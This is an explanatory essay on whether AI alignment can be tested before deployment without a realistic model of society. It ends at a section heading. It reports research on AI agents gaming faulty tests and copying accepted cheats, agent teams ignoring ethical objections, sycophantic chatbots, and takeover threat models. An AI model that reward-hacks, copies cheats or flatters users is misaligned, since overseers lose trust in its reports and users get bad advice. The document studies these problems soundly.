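# Can alignment to human values be tested without a realistic model of society?

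## The argument that alignment needs a society to be tested in

An AI system is aligned to human values if it acts as people would want it to. AI companies test for this before release, mostly by giving the system questions and tasks and scoring its responses. Some critics argue that such tests, however good they get, cannot establish whether a system is aligned. Part of what people want from AI concerns its effects on society, and there is no separate society in which to test those effects first.

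Even if an assistant answers truthfully, writes well and refuses dangerous requests in every test its developer can devise, things may not go well when a billion people rely on it in the same schools, offices and courts. AI is already used on nearly that scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

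A small version of the problem has already appeared in the freelance job market. On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them, gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote cover letters for specific jobs. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5.8 million bids from the eight months around the launch. Anyone testing the tool one letter at a time would have passed it. Letters written with it matched the job posts far more closely (by 1.31 standard deviations on a measure of shared keywords), and there was weaker evidence that access to it won workers a few more replies.

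But employers had been treating a well-tailored letter as a sign of a good worker, and that sign became less useful. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

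How much harm this did is unclear. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, a result they call preliminary, and GPT-4 may have caused some of the drop, since OpenAI had released it only five weeks before the button appeared. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which uses data from the same website, suggests more harm. Galdin and Silbert fitted a mathematical model of the market to the period before AI writing tools spread, then simulated the market without the information in cover letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Nobody has observed these changes in the real market, where the situation was less extreme because workers used the button for only about a sixth of their letters. Still, it matters a good deal to the argument that a model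 of a market and a record of the same market can leave such different impressions.

### The terms

A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little human help. It might edit files, act on websites or hand part of the work to other agents. Deployment means releasing a system for real people to use. A pre-deployment evaluation is any systematic check done before release, such as setting the system exam questions or having testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

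A simulation is a model run forward to see what would happen. Some are made of equations, like Galdin and Silbert's model of a freelance market. Others use many AI-driven characters, who talk and trade in software, to stand in for a human population.

Bengio and colleagues define alignment similarly, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They say these may be the developer's, the user's, a particular community's or those of society as a whole. Most tests concern what the developer or the user wants, but the argument that follows is about society.

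### The argument in four premises

1. Whether an AI system is aligned to human values depends partly on what happens to people and institutions once it is in use.
2. A test of that has to take place in a society, or in a model faithful enough to stand in for one.
3. No such model exists.
4. Trials on the real society cost too much, in harm, in time or in changes that nobody can undo, to come before the decision they should inform.

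It follows that nobody can test, before wide use, whether a system is aligned to human values. Under premise 2, a test must use either the real society or a stand-in for it. Premise 3 rules out the stand-in, and premise 4 rules out the real society.

The conclusion does not imply that any given system is misaligned, or that companies should keep it off the market. Because premise 1 contains the word "partly", ordinary tests can still cover whatever does not depend on society, such as whether a system lies about its own work. Premise 3 describes the present state of simulation and could become false. Premise 4 is a judgement about consequences, so it may hold for one system and fail for another. For example, Freelancer.com could easily have withdrawn its button, but it is harder to withdraw a system that half the hospitals in a country have reorganised themselves around.

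Research on writing shows why the premises belong together. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) studied what many people produce when given the same task. Help from an AI improved each person's work and saved effort, but variety across people declined as more of them adopted the same AI. This is a small example of premise 1, because the loss exists only across the group. It also makes premise 4 harder to avoid by running a small pilot. If the loss grows with adoption, a pilot with few users will show the better writing but little of the sameness.

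Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, complicate this with two randomised trials in which people wrote creatively with AI available. Participants rewarded for originality relative to their peers produced a more varied body of work than those rewarded for quality alone, and copied less of the AI's text word for word. The AI's effect on variety therefore depends on people's incentives, and a model of society would need to get those right as well as people's prose. But someone who doubts premise 2 can fairly point out that Jo and Raghavan learned this from ordinary experiments, without a model of society.

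### Who holds which premise

Premise 1 is the most widely held. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides evaluation into three layers, covering what a system can do, how people interact with it and how it affects the wider systems around it, and treats tests of the technical parts alone as insufficient. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and argues that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, so no amount of work on the model can establish it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the most consequential failure may be people and institutions slowly losing their ability to notice, contest and correct errors. A model with a modest error rate could cause this if the people who used to catch the errors stop looking.

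These three works are about safety, though, while premise 1 is about alignment. A reader could accept everything in them and still use "aligned" only for a property of the AI itself.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, do write about alignment, and they come near premise 2. They treat the behaviour of a deployed system, B, as a function of three things:

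B = f(M, S, C)

A test of the model alone cannot determine how a system will behave unless the software around the model and the context of use stay fixed or make no difference. The software includes the model's instructions, memory and tools. The context is who the users are, what the task is and who oversees it. In the paper's example, two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently when asked about a drug interaction, but no test of the model alone could distinguish them because they use the same one.

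Vishwarupe and colleagues back this with an audit of 16 sets of alignment tests, none of which scored whether a system helps its user check the answer. They also ran an experiment on 180 transcripts from three leading models. The same added instructions to support checking raised one model to the top of the scale and did not change another's score, so a developer cannot validate the surrounding software once and reuse the result. This is good evidence that tests of a model on its own leave things out, but weaker evidence for premise 2 as stated. The context in their formula can be a single clinic, which researchers can visit, and they propose better system-level testing rather than concluding that testing is impossible.

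The *International AI Safety Report* supports a similar but milder claim, that test results before deployment often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. It calls this the "evaluation gap". One of its examples is a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as other models on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The study does show that the standard tests were the wrong ones for detecting these errors, but the inference seems too strong, because the researchers found the errors by testing the models in another way.

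Premise 4 is older than modern AI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". Nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time those effects are clear, the technology is often too embedded in society to control easily. Collingridge did not propose better forecasting as the solution. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. They add that fixing an AI system after deployment is difficult because the fix disrupts everyone who depends on the system.

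The most severe version of the argument comes from people who expect AI to become powerful enough to kill everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the AI people can safely test has no realistic option of taking over, while the AI that needs to have passed the test already does have that option. *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the problem is hard because people cannot try out solutions in advance the way they can in normal engineering. Here the harm in premise 4 is unlimited, because no one would be left to learn from the failed trial. The laboratory also lacks something different in this version, a real opportunity for the AI to seize power. A perfect copy of society would provide that only if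 the AI believed the copy was real.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, comes closest to making the whole argument. Großmann argues that judging alignment by consequences requires a sufficiently accurate model of the world, which is "practically infeasible in open environments". In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds. The help is harmless on present knowledge, but it may become dangerous if a new pathogen later emerges that relies on a closely related binding mechanism. Whether the AI should have helped then depends on facts that nobody knew at the time, and that may not yet have existed. Großmann also describes the cover-letter problem on a larger scale. Public bodies can cope with comments, applications and filings partly because each one takes effort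 to write, and an AI that removes most of that effort can overwhelm an office without breaking any rule.

That covers premise 3 and most of premise 2. Großmann is divided on premise 1. The paper argues strongly that AI's effects on society matter, but it also rejects inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. It proposes that people judge alignment against a target they fix in advance. The paper does not argue for premise 4. It recommends watching AI's effects after deployment and responding quickly, which means learning from the real society.

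Großmann also favours a definition of value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. The definition comes from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers. If this definition is right, no test before release could be enough to establish that a system is aligned, even with a better simulation.

No published work seems to state all four premises together. The argument is a composite, and people who accept one premise often reject another.

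### Ways of resisting it

One of the four main replies is that alignment can be tested without a society, because "aligned" describes how well a system matches a specification or how it is disposed to act. On this view, damage to institutions, however serious, is a different kind of failure.

Another approach is to build a simulation that is good enough. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes running the whole process of training an AI in many different simulated worlds and counting how often it ends badly. Kalai grants that a single inaccurate simulation guarantees nothing, but hopes that a wide enough range would include something like the real world.

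A third reply is to use data from the real society without exposing people to the new model. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next response in past conversations with real users. The last reply is that, although some effects appear only in real use, a company can look for them at less risk by releasing a system to a few people, watching what happens, and widening access only while it can still reverse the release.

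## Whether alignment is a fact about the AI or about its effects on society

Premise 1 is that alignment depends partly on what happens to people and institutions once an AI system is in use. Whether this is true depends on what "aligned" means. McKinlay and colleagues found that definitions in the field were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers on the subject gave none. Most of the disagreement is between three senses of the word. They differ in what evidence would show that a system is misaligned, and so in whether collecting that evidence requires a society.

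### Three senses of "aligned"

In the target sense, a system is aligned if its behaviour matches a specification that somebody fixed in advance. The specification could be a user's instruction, a list of forbidden actions or a long document of principles. One clear breach counts against the system. Suppose a company's rules forbid its assistant from inventing legal citations. If the assistant invents one, it is misaligned in that respect, even if nobody relies on the citation. A tester needs only the rules and a record of what the assistant wrote to find this out.

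In the disposition sense, a system is aligned if it would behave acceptably across situations, including ones nobody has tried. A breach counts against alignment in this sense too, even if the situation is invented. An assistant that gives a password to a fictional colleague has revealed something about how it would treat a real one. But no number of good results can prove that the disposition is sound. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify a property of this kind over an unlimited range of inputs. That limit would remain even with a perfect copy of society. A model of society would still add situations that the testers hadn't thought of.

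In the consequence sense, a system is aligned if using it leaves people and institutions in a state they would want. Evidence of misalignment is a bad outcome caused by its use, which a tester can't find in a transcript. The tester has to look at people and institutions after they have adjusted to the system and estimate how they would have fared without it. This requires a society or a stand-in for one.

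The cover-letter button on Freelancer.com shows that an AI can be aligned in some of these senses but not in others. It met its specification by writing letters that fitted the job posts. If it would have done the same for any worker and any job, it was also aligned in the disposition sense. Yet cover letters in general became less useful to employers.

So premise 1 is true by definition in the consequence sense. In the target and disposition senses it needs an argument.

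### Some targets are about society

In the target sense, how easily alignment can be tested depends largely on what the specification says, even though the specification is just a text. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI could be aligned with and finds a difficulty with each.

| Target | The AI does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person told it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
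| Expressed intentions | what the person meant | People can intend things that are harmful or rest on a mistake |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's choices suggest they prefer | Many sets of preferences fit the same choices, and people who have had little learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | Rational, well-informed people can still want to hurt others |
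| Interests | what is objectively best for the person | Theft may be in someone's interest |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | People disagree about the standards and about who should choose them |

The list has consequences for testing, although Gabriel was writing about what AI should aim at, not how to test it. An observer can often see immediately that an AI has failed to follow an intention. In one of Gabriel's examples, developers trained an AI to maximise its score in a computer boat race, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing. But to check whether an AI has served a person's interests, a tester would have to know how that person's life went afterwards.

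For values, the target sense of alignment removes the need for a society only when the target concerns the AI's conduct. A tester can check a ban on deception one conversation at a time. But one of the principles Gabriel offers as a candidate is the aggregate interest of everyone, weighted towards those who are worst off. This fully qualifies as a target, since a developer could write it down before training begins, yet nobody could tell whether the AI had met it without knowing how everyone was doing.

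Gabriel recommends that developers look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than for the one true moral theory. Checking for endorsement takes real people, though perhaps only a few hundred in a room. Their endorsement might not last, since using AI could change the values by which people later judge it (the problem of performative target shift).

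### Judging an AI by its results

Großmann makes the most developed objection to the consequence sense, starting with the point that outcomes are poor evidence of misalignment. An AI may give a driver correct directions to a bridge that collapses, or it may try to steal a password and fail. Großmann notes that the definitions published in 2026 by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fit this view. Both classify unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

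The objection also applies to the word "unintended". Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or whatever the person would have endorsed if asked. After something has gone wrong, nearly everyone involved can truthfully say that they didn't intend it. If that were enough, "misaligned" would mean little more than "regrettable". Any harm in which an AI played a part would be evidence of misalignment, and no observation could separate misalignment from bad luck. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word "safety" has already broadened somewhat in this way, to include less severe harms and entirely new kinds of harm.

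The last part of the objection concerns time. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2000. Researchers at Google actually published it in 2017. If the AI's operators had asked for a better way to translate text, they would have got one and, judged by what anybody knew in 2000, the AI would have done well.

An assessor who judged the AI by its consequences would reach different verdicts in different years. In 2001 there would be almost nothing to assess, because computers were too slow to make much use of the idea. Some years later there would be better translation, and then chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, and the assessor would have to weigh scientific discoveries against fraud and lost jobs. If Transformers contributed to some severe harm in 2040, the AI of 2000 would count as having been misaligned all along,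 even though it had not changed. The consequence sense of alignment doesn't specify when to make the judgment, or how to divide responsibility between the AI and the many people who later chose to build on its idea, sell the products and leave them unregulated.

A model of society would have been little help here, because one built in 2000 would have had to predict the chips, the amount of online text and the companies that made the invention matter.

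Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, in which a court asks what a person could have known at the time, and concludes that people should judge alignment against a target they fixed beforehand. The comparison is good, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. Driving fast past a school is negligent because of what is likely to happen, even if the driver meant no harm and hit nobody. The court considers only what the driver could have known at the time, but that includes the probable consequences.

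Medical researchers register the outcome they will measure and the length of the follow-up before they give anyone a drug, so that they can't choose a flattering measure later. AI developers could do the same. Freelancer.com could have committed itself to a claim such as "in the months after launch, the correlation between tailored letters and replies will fall by no more than a tenth". This is a claim about consequences, with a deadline. The company couldn't have changed it afterwards, and it would have been false, since the correlation fell by 52%.

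A commitment like this covers only the effects that somebody thought to name, and nobody in 2000 would have named chatbots. Missing the figure also wouldn't show that the button was at fault, because employers' screening habits played a part. The hindsight problem thus defeats a consequence sense with no stated effect and no stated date, but does much less damage to one that has both.

### The case for testing the AI alone

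Many people still prefer to leave effects on society out of the definition of alignment. On this narrow view, developers should set a target for the AI's conduct, test the AI against it, and use another word for any other problems.

One practical reason for the distinction is that a developer can retrain a model that lies but can't control how employers or courts respond to AI. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could fix the problem by withdrawing it. But no change to a model, short of making it write worse letters, would make cover letters as informative to employers as they used to be. If "misaligned" covers both kinds of failure, a finding of misalignment doesn't show who should act or how.

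Another reason not to count social damage as a fault in the AI is that doing so could give an excuse to whoever decided where and how to use it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Locking a gun in a safe that only its owner can open secures that gun, but laws, training and norms keep a society safe from guns. The paper argues that people already misplace blame when they say a model "went rogue", because they are describing a gap in human judgement as an act of the machine.

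People who hold the narrow view can still think that society matters. They can agree with *AI safety is not a model property* that looking at a model alone settles few safety questions, and conclude that alignment is a smaller part of safety than people thought.

But testing that part becomes less useful as it shrinks. Developers test models one at a time partly because they hope that if each one behaves well, a world with many of them will be more or less all right. That is an empirical claim, and researchers have begun to check it.

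### Groups of well-behaved AIs

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which trains its Claude models to follow a published set of principles it calls a constitution. The researchers used that constitution as the target, so the study tests alignment in the target sense.

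The teams and the single agents did 12 tasks in which the profitable course was often the unethical one. In ten, they acted as business consultants on a problem drawn from one of the largest recent cases that a US federal agency had brought against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits, which the real lender Countrywide Financial had tried to do through discriminatory lending. In the team version, AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one of them wrote up a proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and instructions to imagine the discussion before writing.

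The other two tasks involved writing software. One was a news recommender, with data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

An AI grader scored the consultants' proposals against principles from the constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 0.48 lower than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.55 higher on business value. In the software tasks, the ethics scores were based on the number of false stories recommended and sepsis cases missed, and teams scored about 0.15 lower on both.

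Single agents refused the job more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, which could have inflated the gap between them. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, 78% of the gap remained. They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out, without telling them which came from teams. These raters, who were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, also scored teams lower, giving them an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the AI grader's.

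Transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager split up the work, and an agent assigned a financial projection produced it without considering whether the plan was lawful. Agents with broader roles did raise objections by email, but other agents ignored these and left them out of later emails, so the objections never reached the agent writing the proposal. Adding reviewers did not reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent suggested a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the agent whose approval was needed gave it, despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

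Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", and Großmann relies on this finding. Their results with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, are more encouraging. The ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task, but both teams and single agents improved by 0.21, so a team of newer agents did slightly better than an older agent working alone. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble formatting their emails. Training individual models can evidently close most of the gap in some tasks, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

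*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a simpler kind of misbehaviour with many more agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to use any trick to get past the tests. An honest agent could hand in correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

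When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted each piece. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planting one cheat in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But cheating spread much more slowly when honest agents posted warnings, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

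These large effects show that an agent's good score when working alone is poor evidence of how it will behave in a group. It is less clear whether they reveal a property of groups. In several of the experiments, the "team" was a record that Vaid had prepared, which an agent read before doing its own work. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to come from a teammate. Lone agents also cheated without being shown a cheat. When Vaid added a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 with an empty record and no such sentence.

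In the disposition sense, an aligned system behaves acceptably in every situation, including after it reads a colleague's successful cheat or receives a narrow task from a manager. An agent that then cheats, or forgets about the law, was not aligned to begin with. Großmann concedes that none of the studies on groups of agents establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The agents in Shen and colleagues' experiment were not perfectly aligned. Working alone, they averaged 5.2 out of 7 on ethics when they wrote proposals for selling painkillers, even with refusals removed.

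A defender of the narrow view can therefore treat both studies as advice to test models in more situations. Vaid similarly recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work, which takes little extra effort. Some evidence also suggests that a model can pass such tests. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and when shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that models may rank differently in other settings, since another team found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

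Even so, some outcomes depend on the group as well as the individual AI. Doctors can measure how easily one person catches an infection, but the size of an epidemic also depends on how many people that person meets. Similarly, a tester can use an altered file to learn how readily a single agent copies a cheat, but whether 11% or 30% of a network ends up cheating also depends on who sees whose work, how many rounds there are and whether anybody posts a warning.

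However, they are facts about a group of AIs working on coding problems or business proposals. No bank customer was refused a loan in Shen and colleagues' consulting tasks, and the patients in the sepsis task were entries in a dataset. Premise 1 is about people and institutions, and the evidence about them is of a different kind.

### Harm without a misbehaving AI

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutions could fail even if every AI system did exactly what it should. It is a position paper, so it offers an argument and some precedents rather than an experiment. Its central example is the overloaded public office that Großmann also discusses.

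Once AI makes comments and appeals easy to write, each person or campaign has a reason to send more, because more submissions win more attention. But the total slows down the office that receives them for everybody. Many offices are legally required to process whatever arrives. They can use AI to sort it, but then the sorting system's errors affect who gets a hearing. Or they can add fees and more complicated forms, which shut out the people with the least time and money. Something similar happened without AI after the 2020 US election, when activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections.

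Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call one toxic output an alignment problem. They contrast it with a million coherent submissions that comply with every policy but together overwhelm an agency. A tester who read those submissions one by one would find no problem in any of them.

The paper by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues is often useful to people who hold premise 1, but taken literally it contradicts the premise. It uses "alignment" in the narrow sense and assumes that the AI systems are aligned with both their users' intentions and human values. It then argues that alignment isn't enough, because the dangers it describes would remain after alignment was solved.

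*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looks for evidence of the flood in 13 areas of government across 12 countries. It starts with 2,288 possible surges in demand and keeps only the 84, from 11 countries, that officials or a reputable outside source had attributed to the public's use of AI. In most of these cases, ordinary people acting in good faith had used AI to write something and done the rest by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI.

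The damage looks moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but they don't think the surges pose a severe operational risk to governments. They also say their method can't establish how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the surges began before the release of ChatGPT. They worry more about the remedies. Fees and limits on access are quick to introduce and tend to work, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most. Governments had already added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

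Some of the submissions are probably also harmful on their own. Some of the letters to German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people without lawyers had filed in US federal courts. Complaints that showed signs of AI writing cited more law than the rest, yet courts dismissed them more often and earlier, and they were no more likely to win. This may be because people with weak cases turn to AI more or, as the paper suggests, because chatbots tend to agree with their users and so make a weak case feel justified. If the paper's explanation is right, some of these submissions result from assistants giving their users bad advice. A tester could detect such advice with one invented litigant and one hopeless case.

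A clean example of harm without misbehaviour has to exclude such filings and consider only sound claims from people entitled to make them. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many governments budget on the assumption that a good number of these people will never apply. Some governments knowingly tolerate, or even maintain, the paperwork that puts them off. An assistant that helped everyone claim what the law allows would be doing what its users want, but it might also push spending over budget. Its conversations would be hard to fault, and calling the result a harm would mean taking a side on whether the government should have relied on people giving up. The consequence sense requires that people be left as they would want to be, and here claimants and taxpayers may want different things.

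The cover letters are a better example in this respect, because hardly anyone benefits when employers can no longer learn anything from a letter. Even there, the size of the harm is uncertain.

### How much of premise 1 survives

As a claim about an AI's conduct, premise 1 is mostly wrong. Whether an assistant invents citations, imitates cheating or overlooks the law when its task is narrow is a fact about that assistant, and a tester can investigate it with some files and a few invented colleagues. The experiments with groups of agents add many situations worth trying, but those situations mainly involve other AIs, which are easy to copy.

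The premise holds for totals, such as how far a cheat spreads, how many appeals reach an office in a month and how much employers can learn from a letter. These depend on what many people and systems do at once, and inspecting one system won't reveal them. People care about some of these totals, so if an aligned AI is one that acts as people would want, it would be odd to rule them out. Anyone who includes them needs to state in advance which effect they mean, how large it may be and by what date, or they will have no answer to the hindsight problem.

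Someone who uses "aligned" only to describe an AI's conduct can reject even this much. No experiment will change their mind, because the disagreement is about the meaning of a word. Rejecting the claim makes little practical difference, however. A company deciding whether to release a system still needs to know its effects, whatever it calls them, and the argument against testing can be restated with "fit for wide use" in place of "aligned". The weaker step may be the one from saying that total effects matter to saying that testing them requires a realistic model of society. Knowing how many appeals a benefits office's staff can read in a day might be enough to tell whether the office could cope if appeals doubled.

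## How realistic a test world has to be

Under premise 2, a test needs a society or a model faithful enough to stand in for one. How faithful the model must be depends on the question. A model that includes only the number of appeals a benefits office can read in a day may be enough to determine whether the office could cope if appeals doubled. But it can't be used to predict whether appeals will double, or what the office will do if they do.

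### Good enough for what?

Validation means checking a simulation against the real thing it represents. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, treats it as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended use, under the conditions in which people will use it. Before building a model, modellers should decide how accurate it needs to be, and they have to validate it separately for each question it is meant to answer. Sargent also recommends making a model as simple as its purpose allows, because every added detail costs money and needs checking.

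Under the standard known as adequacy for purpose, a model is good enough if it gets right what the question depends on, whatever else it gets wrong. A more intuitive competing standard is that the best model is the most accurate and complete one. Parker (2024) points out in *Model Evaluation* that the choice between such standards affects what an evaluator has to look at. For example, a very accurate model that takes three years to run is a bad model for choosing between flood defences by next year.

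Engineers can use a crash-test dummy to learn whether a new seat belt reduces the force on a driver's chest, because the dummy's weight, joints and ribcage behave enough like a person's. But the dummy doesn't make decisions, so it can't show whether drivers who feel safer will drive faster, and making its ribs more lifelike wouldn't change that.

A flight simulator that doesn't move can still teach pilots to handle an engine failure, provided that its controls and instruments respond as they would in the aircraft. Engineers can match those responses because they have data from real flights. But in a manoeuvre that nobody has flown, the simulator's response is an extrapolation. Sargent makes the more general point that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that passing many checks doesn't guarantee it will pass the next.

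For Sargent, the most important factor in validation is whether anyone can observe the thing being modelled. This is the main support for premise 2, because researchers can't observe a society using a new AI before the AI is released. They can still check a model's assumptions one at a time, such as how fast clerks read, but they can't compare the model's overall prediction with what happened.

### Four things a model of society could get right

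When people call a simulated society realistic, they may mean any of four things. The cover-letter button on Freelancer.com provides an example of each.

- **Single answers:** which of two letters a particular employer would reply to.
- **Average responses to a change:** how much more often employers reply, on average, when a letter fits the job post better.
- **Group behaviour:** what happens when thousands of workers compete for the same jobs and employers learn from the results.
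- **Responses to something that has never existed:** what employers do once anyone can get a well-fitted letter by pressing a button.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If its errors cancel out, it can predict an average correctly while being wrong about most individuals. It can also predict every individual's answer to a survey but fail to predict what those people do when they can see each other's choices. Researchers can check all of these predictions against existing records, but a model that matched every record from 2022 could still have been wrong about the button.

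A test of a new AI needs the last item on the list, though how much this matters depends on how new the AI is. If a company makes a popular assistant slightly faster, people will probably go on using it much as before, so past behaviour is a reasonable guide. Past behaviour is a worse guide when an AI removes a difficulty or limit that other people's habits relied on, such as the effort of writing a good letter.

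Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, explain that matching the past isn't enough, because a simulation may reproduce a social pattern without containing its cause. Similarly, a barometer predicts the weather quite well, but moving its needle won't stop a storm. In older simulations, programmers wrote the causes in as rules, such as "buy if the price falls below this level". Simulations whose characters run on language models can produce realistic patterns without such rules, which makes it hard to tell where the patterns come from. The characters may be reasoning as people do, or the language model may be drawing on descriptions of similar events in its training data.

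Zhao and colleagues conclude that a simulation that only reproduces a pattern cannot test an intervention nobody has tried. They accept that it can be useful for prediction where people can compare it with real outcomes. They also found that researchers often judge these simulations by whether the characters seem believable, which tests how well the characters are written more than whether the simulation gets the causes right.

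### When people adapt to the change

Economists have faced this problem too. By the early 1970s, they had built large models of national economies from equations fitted to past data, and governments used these models to compare policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models could forecast the next few months well and still provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy.

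This argument is now called the Lucas critique. The equations describe how firms and households behave, which depends partly on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations and so changes their behaviour, and the old equations stop being true. Even equations estimated perfectly under the old conditions could be wrong under the new ones.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates of its effect assumed that firms would expect the credit to last forever. But governments wanted to use such credits temporarily, to get firms to invest during a slump, and a firm that expects a credit to end next year has a reason to buy sooner. Lucas calculated that a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of the standard estimate. In an extreme case, where the credit came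 often and never lasted, the effect was about 7 times the estimate. Lucas thought the 4.5 figure would be somewhat lower if firms took longer to adjust, but an error close to this size would still make the estimate useless for planning.

The cover-letter market closely follows the pattern. An equation fitted to records from before the button would have predicted that better tailoring would lead to a large rise in replies, on the assumption that employers would keep reading tailored letters as they always had.

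Lucas thought economists could still forecast the effects of policy. They can model what people want and know, then work out how those people would behave under a new rule. This works best if the rule is stable and everyone understands it, because then the economist and the people in the model expect the same things. For the cover letters, it would mean modelling employers as people who want able workers and learn which signs to trust. Galdin and Silbert's model of the same website did something like this.

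This remedy is hard to apply to new AI systems. Lucas thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to accurately assess a tax credit introduced in 1962, because it was so new that nobody could say what firms had expected. Firms were at least familiar with taxes, whereas neither the people who encounter a new kind of AI nor its developers know what it will do next year.

The Lucas critique shows that past patterns of behaviour can break down when policy changes, but not how often they do. Keynesian economists later questioned whether it explained much about the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together. Some habits barely change when policy does. A model of society therefore needs to be right about which behaviour will stay the same, which is a more specific requirement than general realism.

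### When the AI moves its own target

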